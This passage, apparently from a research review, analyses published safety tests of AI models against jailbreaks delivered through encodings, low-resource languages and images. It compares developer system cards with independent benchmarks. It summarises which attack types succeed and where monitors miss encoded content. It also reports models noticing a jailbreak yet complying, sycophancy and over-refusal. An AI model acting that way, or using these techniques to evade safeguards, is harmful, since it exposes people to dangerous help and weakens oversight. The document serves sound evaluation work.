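With a rate of 1% and 1,000 requests, the margin of error is 0.6 percentage points in either direction, more than half the rate itself. OpenAI did not publish the number of requests with these scores. The rise in the extremism rate from 1.4% for GPT-5.5 to 2.5% for Sol would be statistically significant only with more than about 1,200 requests, while the difference between GPT-5.4 and Sol would be significant with fewer than 300. OpenAI described the regressions as minor and not statistically significant.

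Results from different cards are even harder to compare. GPT-5.1 Thinking's unsafe rate for self-harm was 6.4% in November 2025 and 1.6% in July 2026, a larger change than the difference between any two models in the July results. The improvement may be real, since OpenAI had promised to work on this weakness and its later figures come from updated versions of older models. But the company also changes its policies, graders and test data, and it warns against comparing scores across cards.

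OpenAI had the same problem with its standard text set and replaced it with a harder one. On the harder set, it measured unsafe rates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranging from 1.3% for nonviolent crime to 29.2% for gore, which leaves room for later models to do better or worse.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), in March 2026 the company introduced a harder test for text jailbreaks, in which the attacker adapts over several messages. OpenAI did not change its image test. The new text test showed a large improvement from GPT-5.1 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking, whereas the average unsafe rate with images fell only from 1.3% to 1.0%.

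OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra, the newest flagship in this series, generally did better with images than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on hate declined, but the change was not statistically significant, and Sol's score of 99.9% in July had left almost no room for improvement.

OpenAI has a more realistic test, but it leaves out images. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the model write new final replies to past ChatGPT conversations and counted the violations. This let the company forecast rates as low as a few violations per 100,000 replies. The test excluded conversations that contained anything besides text, so the forecast can't show how often Sol gives harmful answers about pictures in everyday use.

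The image scores don't measure over-refusal either, so a model that declined to discuss any picture would score 100%. OpenAI measures refusals of legitimate requests elsewhere, and found that Astra refused fewer of them than earlier models while handling harmful requests more safely. A similar measurement for pictures would help people who rely on a model to read letters and labels to them.

Some newer safeguards examine images directly instead of extracting their text. For its image generator ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI uses a safety model that accepts both text and images. It checks everything a user sends to the generator and then the finished picture, and can block either. Such a model can assess a photograph and a sentence together, which GPT-4V's text reader could not do. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images.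 Neither safeguard shows how well ChatGPT handles a harmful question about a photograph, because the first protects an image generator and the second covers only one type of content.

### Encoded text among the jailbreaks

OpenAI's published jailbreak results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra don't list encoded text as a category, but the company may well have tested it. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI describes jailbreaks as "adversarial or out-of-distribution prompts" (attacks, or inputs unlike those in training), and a message in Morse code would fit that description.

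OpenAI's test of known jailbreaks, which it replaced in March 2026, was the test most likely to include encoded text. OpenAI had adapted it from the benchmark by Souly and colleagues, whose human graders had rated replies in Base64. But OpenAI reported GPT-5's results by type of harm and GPT-5.1's as a single score, so neither showed how well each jailbreak method worked. GPT-5.1 Thinking avoided unsafe replies 96.7% of the time. The remaining 3.3% could have come from one encoding that nearly always worked or from rare failures across many methods, and these two problems would need different fixes.

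OpenAI's later tests depend less on a list of known tricks. For Astra, OpenAI used attacker models to generate a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity that had got past earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This is a sensible way to test for mismatched generalization, because possible encodings are unlimited and a developer needs to know how a model responds to unfamiliar attacks. Astra had high refusal rates on these prompts.

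The result is still only indirect evidence about encodings, because an attacker model searches for whatever works on its target. If Base64 had stopped working on earlier GPT models, the attacker would probably have rarely used it, and a new model that had become vulnerable to it again could still have scored well.

Astra's other test lets attackers change their approach as the conversation develops. OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in every one of a given number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent chance $p$ of succeeding, the model would withstand $n$ attempts with probability

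$$(1-p)^n$$

A model that resisted 99% of single attempts would withstand 100 in a row only about 37% of the time. Yong and colleagues had applied the same strict rule to their four low-resource languages. The rule reflects a persistent attacker more realistically than a single-attempt rate does, but OpenAI again doesn't break the results down by technique.

OpenAI's 2024 research on deliberative alignment is still the most informative test of encodings that a developer has published. In it, safety training in plain English carried over to encoded jailbreaks. The research tested a training method and doesn't show how the model on sale today responds to encoded requests.

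### What outside testers looked for

Developers also hire outsiders to attack their models, who are free to use images and codes. Over 400 of these testers spent more than 5,000 hours on GPT-5 for OpenAI. The company organised the work around goals, including violent attacks, biological weapons and jailbreaks that reliably evade its safeguards. In one campaign, 25 people with defence, intelligence and security backgrounds tried to get help planning violence. Their common tactics included posing as authority figures and claiming a legitimate safety need. OpenAI doesn't mention codes or images among these tactics in its summary.

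Microsoft's red team tested GPT-5 on an even larger scale, with more than 70 experts and nearly a million automated conversations across 18 areas of harm. It found the model highly resistant to generic single-message jailbreaks, and its experts noted marked improvements in several languages. Most encoding attacks can fairly be described as generic single-message jailbreaks, so this is mildly reassuring, but OpenAI's account gives no specific results for encodings or images.

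By 2026, developers were focusing mainly on universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without changes. Encodings are natural candidates because the same short program can convert any request. Four private firms spent more than a month looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours for an automated search. The company gave outside testers more information than a real attacker would have, including the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. OpenAI reports that it fixed everything the firms found before release. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its own testing and expected further work to find more.

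This testing covered biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI checked whether the model could still do difficult work after a jailbreak. An encoding that garbled long technical answers would fail that check, which is reasonable if the concern is a sophisticated cyberattack. But the same encoding might work well enough for a short piece of hate speech, which the testing was not designed to find.

Public competitions and bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses, can have the same bias. In Anthropic's public trial of its Constitutional Classifiers, for example, the goal was a universal jailbreak, so someone who found a code that worked on one question had a reason to keep looking for something broader. Such a trial is good for finding the most dangerous weakness, but it doesn't show which kinds of input a model can handle.

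### Stronger protection for severe harms

OpenAI's newest classifiers also focus on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A fast classifier first checks whether each GPT-5.6 conversation is about one of these areas. If so, a slower safety model examines the conversation and can block the reply. Questions about fraud, hate speech or self-harm don't trigger this system, so protection there comes mainly from the model's training and OpenAI's general moderation.

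For Sol and Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal numbers, called activations, as it generates a reply. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether the text is harmful. In principle, these classifiers can work on encoded requests and images because they use the main model's internal representation of the input. This brings the safeguards closer to matching the model's abilities, as Wei and colleagues called for. Luna, the smallest model, does not have activation classifiers.

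OpenAI tested the whole monitoring system on difficult examples and published the share it caught, in percent:

| Area | User's message | Model's reply | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7 | 89.7 | 94.8 |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9 | 79.8 | 80.6 |

If "overall" means that the system caught either the message or the reply, the two checks often missed the same cases. In cybersecurity, if the checks failed independently, both would miss about 5% of cases (25.1% of 20.2%), but the system missed 19.4%. The overlap could be larger for encoded conversations, since a monitor that can't decode the text will miss both the question and the answer. OpenAI's figures don't separate examples with encoded text or images from those in plain text, so they don't show whether the activation classifiers overcome this problem.

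Anthropic made a similar choice about which harms to cover. Its Constitutional Classifiers address encoded text directly but focus on weapons capable of mass casualties. A company can reasonably put most of its effort where a single failure could kill many people. But a low jailbreak success rate for encoded questions about nerve agents is poor evidence that encoded questions about credit-card fraud would also be blocked.

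### No standard list of formats

Languages are much easier to check. Anyone can compare the seven languages Anthropic tested with the twelve that Yong and colleagues tried and see that Anthropic did not test Zulu. Every developer means the same thing by a language's name, and speaker estimates show roughly how many people a gap affects.

Encodings have no equivalent list, because people can invent new ones, combine old ones or encode only part of a message, and most of the results have no name. An encoding's relevance also depends on whether the model can read it. For example, testing GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in Base64 revealed little because the model mostly could not read Base64. A developer would therefore have to revise its list for every new model, and a count such as "20 encodings tested" would mean little unless the developer also reported which ones the model could read.

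Images are also hard to classify. A screenshot, a handwritten note, a photograph of a weapon and a picture with altered pixels all count as image input, but they test different abilities and call for different defences. Two developers could each report a safety score of 99% for images even if one had tested only offensive photographs and the other only images of printed requests.

OpenAI's method from 2023 avoids some of these difficulties. A developer can send the same harmful requests as plain text, as screenshots and in a few common codes, then publish the rate for each format beside the plain-text rate. The developer can also send harmless requests in each format to measure over-refusal and check that the model understands the format.

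Developers have a reason to withhold some results, because a table of failures by encoding would show attackers which encoding to use. OpenAI's public account of GPT-5.6's safeguards leaves out details that could help attackers. This concern is much weaker for Base64, Morse code and screenshots of plain text, which researchers have described publicly since 2023, and weaker still for any format a developer believes it has fixed.

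## Independent tests of models from 2025 and 2026

Outside researchers can supply some of the information that developers leave out by sending the same harmful requests to many companies' models. Their recent tests suggest that translating a request makes little difference to most leading models, at least in the languages tested. Some open models still do worse outside English, and results for images vary greatly between models.

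### MultiJail on newer models

The most direct comparison with 2023 is a rerun of MultiJail, Deng and colleagues' set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) ran it on 13 models and collected 81,900 answers. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, and the rest worked at the Korea AI Safety Institute, a government body.

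The average unsafe rate was 24.5% in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2% in the high-resource ones (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), a gap of 2.3 percentage points. With the languages grouped the same way, the gaps in the 2023 results were 7.2 points for GPT-4 and 11.5 for ChatGPT. The table shows the gap for each of the 13 models. A positive number means the unsafe rate was higher in the low-resource languages.

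| Model | Developer | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | −1.5 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | −1.1 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | −0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Google | +0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral AI | +8.8 |
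| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | LG | +9.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | +17.4 |

The last three models account for the whole average gap, and the average difference across the other ten is −0.2 points. Llama 3.1 8B, EXAONE 3.5 and Gemma-2-9B are small models from 2024, although Lee and colleagues describe all 13 models as releases from 2025 or 2026. Mistral Large 3 is therefore the only recent model on the list with a large gap. Because it is a big model, its result is evidence against the idea that scale alone closes the gap.

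Lee and colleagues list a gap of 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro, although they write that all the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had gaps within one point. Gemini 3 Pro's gap is still much smaller than GPT-4's in 2023.

They also report that the overall gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.24), meaning that chance alone would produce one at least this large about a quarter of the time. This does not fit the size of their test. If every language contributed equally, the low-resource group supplied 24,570 answers and the high-resource group 32,760. The standard error of the difference is then about

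$$\sqrt{\frac{0.245 \times 0.755}{24{,}570} + \frac{0.222 \times 0.778}{32{,}760}} \approx 0.0036$$

or 0.36 percentage points, and the gap is more than six times as large. This calculation treats the answers as independent, which they are not, because the same requests recur in every language and for every model. But the chi-squared test that Lee and colleagues used makes the same assumption. They also mark the gaps for Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 3 as significant but not the larger ones for EXAONE 3.5 and Llama 3.1, which can't be right if every model gave the same number of answers. The overall gap is probably real, but small and limited to a few models.

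The unsafe rates are surprisingly high. In 2023, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to about 1% of these requests in English, yet the newer models averaged 22.2% in the high-resource languages. The number of answers works out at 630 per model and language, or two for each request, which Lee and colleagues don't explain. They may have asked everything twice, or followed Deng and colleagues in sending each request once alone and once with a role-play prompt. In the second case, half of the answers would be responses to a jailbreak, which could explain the high rates, and the rerun would mix accidental with deliberate misuse. A stricter judge could also have raised the rates.

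Lee and colleagues do not name the judge that labelled the MultiJail answers, and its errors could affect both the overall level of harmful answers and the gap between languages. In their main study, they compared 14 possible judges with human labels. Nearly all did worse on the Korean translation than on the original English material. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 in English and 0.65 in Korean. A judge could be weaker still in Javanese. If it missed harmful answers more often in Javanese than in English, the true gap would be larger than the reported one.

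MultiJail's requests have also been public since 2023, and most of the English originals for longer. Any developer could have trained a model to refuse them, either deliberately or by collecting web pages that quote them. Equal scores on MultiJail are therefore weaker evidence of how a model handles requests it has never seen.

The choice of languages also limits the result. The rerun did not cover Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani, the four low-resource languages in which Yong, Menghini and Bach had the most success against GPT-4. Bengali was the only low-resource language in both tests, and GPT-4 had failed far less often in Bengali than in Zulu.

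### Less harmful answers in Korean

In their main study, Lee and colleagues found that models were safer in Korean, contrary to what they expected. The prompts seem to be part of the reason.

The test used 1,235 requests about weapons, political violence, crime, and sensitive military or infrastructure information. Expert red-teamers wrote the requests in English, most of them with jailbreak wording, and native Korean speakers translated them. For 670 requests tied to a particular country, the translators also made versions that replaced American agencies, people and places with Korean counterparts. Each of these 670 requests had four versions, pairing English or Korean with an American or Korean setting. Comparing the versions separates the effect of the language from that of the setting, which translation alone can't do.

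The researchers tested 14 models and scored how much harmful detail each answer contained. Every request came with up to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer named a specific dangerous material. Three language models voted on each question. The score for one answer was

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the majority found the harmful detail and 0 if not, and $w_i$ is a weight from 1 to 3 for its severity. A refusal scored 0. If a request had three questions with weights of 3, 2 and 1, an answer containing only the most severe detail would score 3/6. Averaging over all requests and multiplying by 100 gives a risk score from 0 to 100.

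For requests not tied to a country, the risk score was on average 10.2 points lower in Korean than in English. An answer can also score lower by containing fewer harmful details, so this does not mean that models refused 10% more requests. All of the 14 models except Qwen 3 and Gemini 3 Pro scored lower in Korean, and Mistral Large 3 dropped the most, by 28 points. Moving the setting from the United States to Korea lowered the score by another 4.5 points on average.

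One possible reason is that the jailbreaks worked less well after translation. The red-teamers had repeatedly refined their prompts against American models, and translating them into Korean might have lost some of the wording that made them effective. ChatGPT's rate of unsafe responses had similarly fallen when Deng and colleagues translated an English role-play prompt.

Lee and colleagues tested this by reducing every request to one or two plain sentences without any jailbreak wording. They measured the share of requests that each model answered, with Gemini 3.1 Pro deciding what counted as a refusal. On average, the models answered 9.6% of requests, and the average difference between English and Korean shrank to 0.9 percentage points. The 10.2 figure measures harmful detail and the 0.9 figure counts answers, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much of the effect came from the wording.

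The average of 0.9 also combines opposite results. The five closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, answered 4.5 points fewer requests in Korean than in English, while the five open models from outside Korea answered 6.0 points more. Of the four Korean models, Naver's HyperCLOVA X answered 15.0 points fewer in Korean, Kakao's Kanana 2 answered 7.1 points fewer, and the other two showed almost no difference.

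On plain requests, the open models still had the weakness that researchers found in 2023, even though Korean has far more training text than Zulu. Their lower risk scores on the original prompts seem to have come mainly from jailbreaks that worked less well in Korean. The closed models were more cautious in Korean with both kinds of prompt.

Some models also refused harmless requests up to about twice as often in Korean as in English, much as Claude Opus 4.5 did in Arabic and Hindi in Anthropic's tests, so their extra caution does not necessarily reflect better judgement. When Lee and colleagues excluded refusals, 12 of the 14 models still gave significantly less harmful answers in Korean, so refusals explain only part of the result. They take this as a sign that the answers themselves were safer, but a model that writes less detailed answers in Korean, or partly misunderstands a translated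 jailbreak, would produce the same pattern.

Judging errors are unlikely to explain the whole drop. People labelled five models' answers to the different versions of a sample of 97 requests. All five models scored lower in Korean, though the difference was statistically significant for only two.

The effect was also far from uniform. In the 1,048 cases where changing only the language changed a model's safety outcome, the model refused only in Korean in 711 and only in English in 336. In about a third of the cases where the model's reasoning was readable, the model identified the jailbreak but answered anyway. Ifebi and colleagues had found a similar failure inside smaller models. The new evidence is only suggestive, because another model classified the reasoning and written reasoning may not reflect what determined the answer.

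The setting could matter as much as the language. Claude Opus 4.5 answered a request about obtaining an illegal gun in Dallas but refused the same request about Incheon, citing Korean law. Other models became less careful when the setting moved to Korea. A developer that only translates its English tests would miss both kinds of difference.

Other Korean research has found higher risks. According to Lee and colleagues, prompts adapted to Korean culture succeeded more often than direct translations in the CAGE benchmark, and culturally specific inputs, especially images, were more effective than generic ones in the KSAFE-MM benchmark. CAGE used prompts written by a language model and covered a broader range of harms, while KSAFE-MM included new questions about sensitive Korean history and society. Replacing an American agency with a Korean one in a prompt does not test whether a model recognizes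 a harm specific to Korea.

### Zulu again

*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* is the closest available retest of GPT-4's failures in Zulu. Two researchers at Stellenbosch University in South Africa tested seven models in Zulu, Xhosa, Swahili and Afrikaans. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3 mini, and none was from the newest generation when the results appeared in May 2026. People, rather than a language model, labelled the answers.

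For the single-message test, the researchers machine-translated requests from MultiJail, translated them back into English, and kept only the 47 whose meaning changed least. DeepSeek-V3 was the only model with a harmful response rate above 10% in any language, at 17.4% in Zulu (about eight answers) and 13.0% in Swahili (about six). Every model had its lowest rate in English, but the differences between languages were not significant for any single model.

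GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both stayed below 10%, which is the best evidence that OpenAI's later models handled Zulu better than GPT-4 had. These figures are not directly comparable with the 53% that Yong, Menghini and Bach measured, because their 520 requests were different. Selecting the cleanest translations may also have favoured short, explicit requests, which are easier for a model to understand and refuse.

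The Swahili results don't show that plain translation has become less effective. The researchers point to a much larger improvement in Swahili, from a harmful response rate of 83.49% for ChatGPT in 2023, but that figure matches Deng and colleagues' results with an added role-play prompt, which the new test did not use. When Deng and colleagues sent ChatGPT the Swahili requests without that prompt, they measured a rate of only 7.94%.

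Longer conversations worked much better than single messages in every language. The researchers replayed 55 conversations that had got a model to give harmful help in English. The average success rate was 72.7% in English, 69.4% in Afrikaans, 62.3% in Swahili, 49.1% in Zulu and 45.7% in Xhosa. The models gave more irrelevant or garbled replies in Zulu and Xhosa, so the lower rates there probably reflect poor translations more than better safeguards.

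When native speakers improved the opening message and continued the conversations themselves, the success rate rose to 61.7% in Zulu and 58.0% in Xhosa. The researchers conclude that translation quality is the critical factor. However, the native speakers could also adapt to each reply, and a similar exercise in English, which involved no translation, raised the rate from 72.7% to 88.1%.

These conversations revealed a serious weakness that was not specific to low-resource languages, since English did no better. They also show why a good result for single messages in Zulu is weak evidence about longer exchanges in Zulu. Anthropic's published results by language cover only single messages.

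### Where gaps remain

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, August 2026) found a persistent safety gap between languages. The researchers searched three databases and narrowed about 1,500 papers down to 50.

Some of their main evidence is old. They cite the 79% combined success rate against GPT-4, the threefold difference Deng and colleagues reported, and rates of 67% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for GPT-4 with mixed-language prompts. These results show that a gap existed in 2023 and 2024, but not that it persists in current models. A review of published studies always lags behind the models, particularly when it gives a 2023 experiment the same weight as one from 2026.

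A 2026 study of 12 Indic languages found that models were less safe in languages with fewer resources. It also found that requiring a strict answer format made models refuse more often but did not prevent jailbreaks, so a higher refusal rate was not a reliable sign of safety. A 2025 study found that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave Hausa speakers answers describing toxic local products as safe for people.

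The Hausa failure differs from most of those in MultiJail because the request is harmless. A person asks whether a product is safe, and the model needs to identify the product and warn that it is dangerous rather than refuse to answer. Translating a list of harmful English requests into Hausa would not reveal this problem, because the question arises from products sold locally.

Small open models also have gaps. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* tested how readily six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters agree with a user's harmful or biased opinion, in 38 languages and on topics ranging from technology to illegal activities. The researchers gave each model an opinion and two prepared replies, one that agreed and one that disagreed or refused. They scored each reply by how probable it was under the model, averaging the log-probabilities of its tokens so that longer replies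 were not at a disadvantage. The model counted as agreeing if the agreeable reply scored higher. Bad grammar could not distort the result because the models did not write any answers.

All six models agreed more often in the five languages with the least coverage, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in high-resource languages. The gap ranged from 11.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36.4 for Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages. It was no smaller on safety-critical topics. Qwen2.5-7B's gap was 19.8 points on those topics and 18.2 on neutral ones.

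The test doesn't measure whether a model would refuse to help with a crime. A model may also prefer one of two prepared replies but write something different when it generates its own. A reply that disagrees could lose because its translation sounds unnatural in Lao. Two fluent speakers per language checked the translations, with 90.2% raw agreement, which makes widespread errors less likely.

The researchers also link the failures to how models divide text into tokens. Models tend to break words in under-represented languages into more pieces, which might make it harder to apply what they learned in English. But the paper measures this by counting the tokens between spaces, and Khmer, Lao and Burmese do not normally put a space between every word. Their high counts would then partly reflect spacing conventions, so the measure is weak support for this explanation.

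### Language, model and judge

The studies tested different things, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Comparisons within a single study are the most reliable, because the requests and the judging stay the same while one factor changes.

The choice of model can reverse the result. On the same plain Korean requests, with the same classifier, closed models did better than in English and open models did worse. Someone who tested only GPT-5.2 and Claude would therefore miss the gap that remains in open models.

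The choice of language matters just as much. In the sycophancy test, Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M agreed with users about as often in low-resource languages such as Hindi and Tamil as in high-resource ones, but both did much worse in Khmer, Lao and Burmese. Researchers classed Hindi as low-resource in that test, Bengali in MultiJail, and Zulu in both the GPT-4 experiment and the Stellenbosch study, but a result for one of these languages doesn't reliably predict results for the others.

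Results also vary with the judges and definitions used. Lee and colleagues planned to use o4-mini to identify refusals, but switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro because o4-mini too often counted a reply as compliance when it wasn't. Such errors matter most when actual compliance is rare. If a model answers 2% of harmful requests in both Korean and English, and the classifier wrongly adds another 3% in Korean but only 1% in English, the measured rates would be 5% and 3% even though the model complies equally often in both languages.

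Earlier results for recent models fit this pattern. In one test, OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4-mini refused nearly every request in every language configuration. In another, the open model Olmo-3.1-32B failed only on translated requests. Closed models often come with classifiers that downloaded open models lack, so training alone may not explain the difference.

Independent researchers also keep testing the same languages, which is part of the growing research gap that Yong, Ermis and colleagues described in their 2025 survey. Lemofouet and colleagues found fewer safety benchmarks for African languages than for the languages of other multilingual regions. They list benchmarks for Southeast Asia and for Singapore's mix of languages, and several global ones that include Hindi or Bengali.

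Retesting a language is much cheaper when it already has a benchmark. Lee and colleagues could rerun MultiJail in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese because native speakers had translated it three years earlier, but Guarani would have required commissioning a new translation. Bengali appears in MultiJail, XSafety and the newer LinguaSafe benchmark, and each result makes it easier to track how models perform in Bengali over time. Neither the MultiJail rerun nor the Stellenbosch study covered Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani, so they don't show whether GPT-4's failures in those languages persist in its successors.

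### Images under controlled conditions

Tests with images have the same problem of several factors changing at once. A jailbreak may combine a harmful request, persuasive wording and a picture, and its success rate does not reveal which of them mattered. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, separated these factors by testing every combination of:

- 272 harmful aims, from fraud to violence
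- six ways of wording the request
- five kinds of related picture, such as a dangerous scene or an official-looking document
- two ways of delivering the instructions, as typed text or as text in an image

This gives 16,320 test cases. The researchers ran all of them on 16 vision-language models and had GPT-5 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for eight of the models. Its last column gives the absolute difference, in percentage points, between the rates for typed and pictured instructions.

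| Model | All requests | Cyber abuse | Violence | Typed and pictured text: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.0 | 15.1 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19.8 | 37.6 | 11.2 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.5 | 39.6 | 11.9 | 34.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.8 | 53.3 | 23.3 | 34.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 40.6 | 42.0 | 49.0 | 50.5 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 42.6 | 55.0 | 26.9 | 4.1 |
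| GLM-4.6V | 78.4 | 93.1 | 73.7 | 1.5 |

GLM-4.6V, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, gave harmful answers 36 times as often as GPT-5. Neither a model's openness nor its developer is a good predictor of how well it resists attacks. Alibaba's open Qwen3-VL-8B resisted them better than Gemini 3 Flash and far better than Alibaba's hosted Qwen3-VL-Plus, where attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time.

GPT-5 was both the judge and the model with the best score, which could have helped it. If GPT-5 tends to classify a certain kind of answer as harmless, it may both give such answers and fail to mark them as harmful. This could affect its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it can hardly explain the difference between 2% and 78%. A second judge from another company would have helped settle the ranking of the top models.

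The wording of the request usually mattered most. Changing only the wording moved the attack success rate by up to 90.8 percentage points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 8.8 points for GPT-5. Much of what such a benchmark measures is therefore resistance to persuasive wording, which is also a problem in requests without images.

Related pictures still made attacks more successful. Without a picture, attacks succeeded 34.8% of the time on average. Related pictures raised that rate by 8.5 to 13.0 points, and documents that seemed to authorise the request raised it the most. A blank image or a photograph of nature changed it by at most 2.2 points. The researchers suggest that models give too much weight to apparent authority. Liu and colleagues found a similar effect with related photographs in 2023.

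Putting the instructions in an image no longer made attacks more successful on average. Attacks succeeded 50.7% of the time with typed instructions and 40.6% with pictured ones. The models misread pictured instructions more often, but a gap remained when misread cases were excluded (50.9% and 42.3%). In Gong and colleagues' FigStep test, by contrast, pictures of text had nearly doubled the average success rate. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026), Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues also note evidence that methods based on pictured text have become less effective against leading models.

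Wang and colleagues' results differ from FigStep's partly because the studies were designed differently. FigStep compared pictures with plain typed questions, whereas Wang and colleagues used jailbreak wording in both the pictures and the typed requests. Their typed requests already succeeded half the time, so pictures had less room to raise the success rate. The result is good evidence that putting text in a picture doesn't automatically make it more dangerous, but it doesn't show that models which refuse plain typed requests now refuse the same requests as images.

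The difference between typed text and text in images also depended heavily on the model. It was at least 34 points for Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. The overall averages are possible only if all three were less safe with typed instructions. Testing such a model only with text in images would make it look much safer than it is, the opposite of the concern in 2023.

### Ordinary requests with images

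MMJailBench used jailbreak wording throughout, so it measures deliberate misuse. In *EviSafe*, Li and Liu (2026) tested mostly straightforward requests, whose danger often depended on the combination of text and image. They gave 11 vision-language models up to 1,181 scenarios each. Each scenario's reference label specified whether the model should answer, answer with caution, warn or refuse. Some scenarios were harmless requests about sensitive subjects, so excessive caution also counted as a mistake.

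No model chose the right level of caution in more than 52.8% of scenarios. In scenarios labelled as needing a warning or a refusal, Claude Opus 4.6 answered anyway 20.7% of the time, the lowest rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 54.0% of the time and an older LLaVA model 67.7%. But Claude Opus 4.6 was also too cautious in 29.6% of all scenarios, and its low rate of unsafe answers came partly from refusing or warning when it should have helped.

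These rates are much higher than the roughly 1% that OpenAI reports for its own models on image requests. Even Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on EviSafe than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did against jailbreaks in MMJailBench. Definitions explain much of these differences. MMJailBench requires substantial help with a harmful aim. EviSafe counts an answer as unsafe if the model should have warned the user and didn't, even if the answer contains no instructions for causing harm, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 54% does not mean that it helped with more than half of the dangerous requests.

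EviSafe also relied heavily on GPT-5.4, which helped write the labels and then judged the answers against those labels without seeing the images. Human reviewers agreed with 92.5% of its verdicts on the models' decisions in a sample of 200. This suggests that GPT-5.4 read the answers accurately, but an error in a label could still count against a model that had responded sensibly.

Li and Liu also asked each model to describe what made a scenario safe or unsafe. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models averaged about 71 for identifying the relevant text and the same for the relevant part of the image, but only 43.6 for explaining how the two combined. A model may recognise a dangerous object and understand the question without connecting the question to the use of that object. Training examples of refusals would not teach this connection if the harm is in the text alone or the picture alone.

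Models that recognised a danger did not always answer safely either. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision chose the right level of caution 51.1% of the time when asked to assess a scenario, but 31.0% when answering the user directly. This suggests that fixing some failures requires better training in how to respond rather than better image understanding.

Another test removed the danger from each scenario, for example by editing an object out of the image. A well-calibrated model should refuse the original and answer the safe version. Claude Opus 4.6 responded cautiously to 77.9% of the dangerous originals and then answered 74.9% of the corresponding safe versions. Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision was cautious with only 37.0% of the originals but answered 96.4% of the corresponding safe versions. Comparing only unsafe rates would make Claude look far better and miss that it still refused or warned in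 about a quarter of these cases after the danger was removed.

Researchers also continue to report successful jailbreaks of current models with ciphers and images. Azulay and colleagues found that an ordinary text classifier could catch many of the harmful answers, because they were readable even when the requests were disguised.
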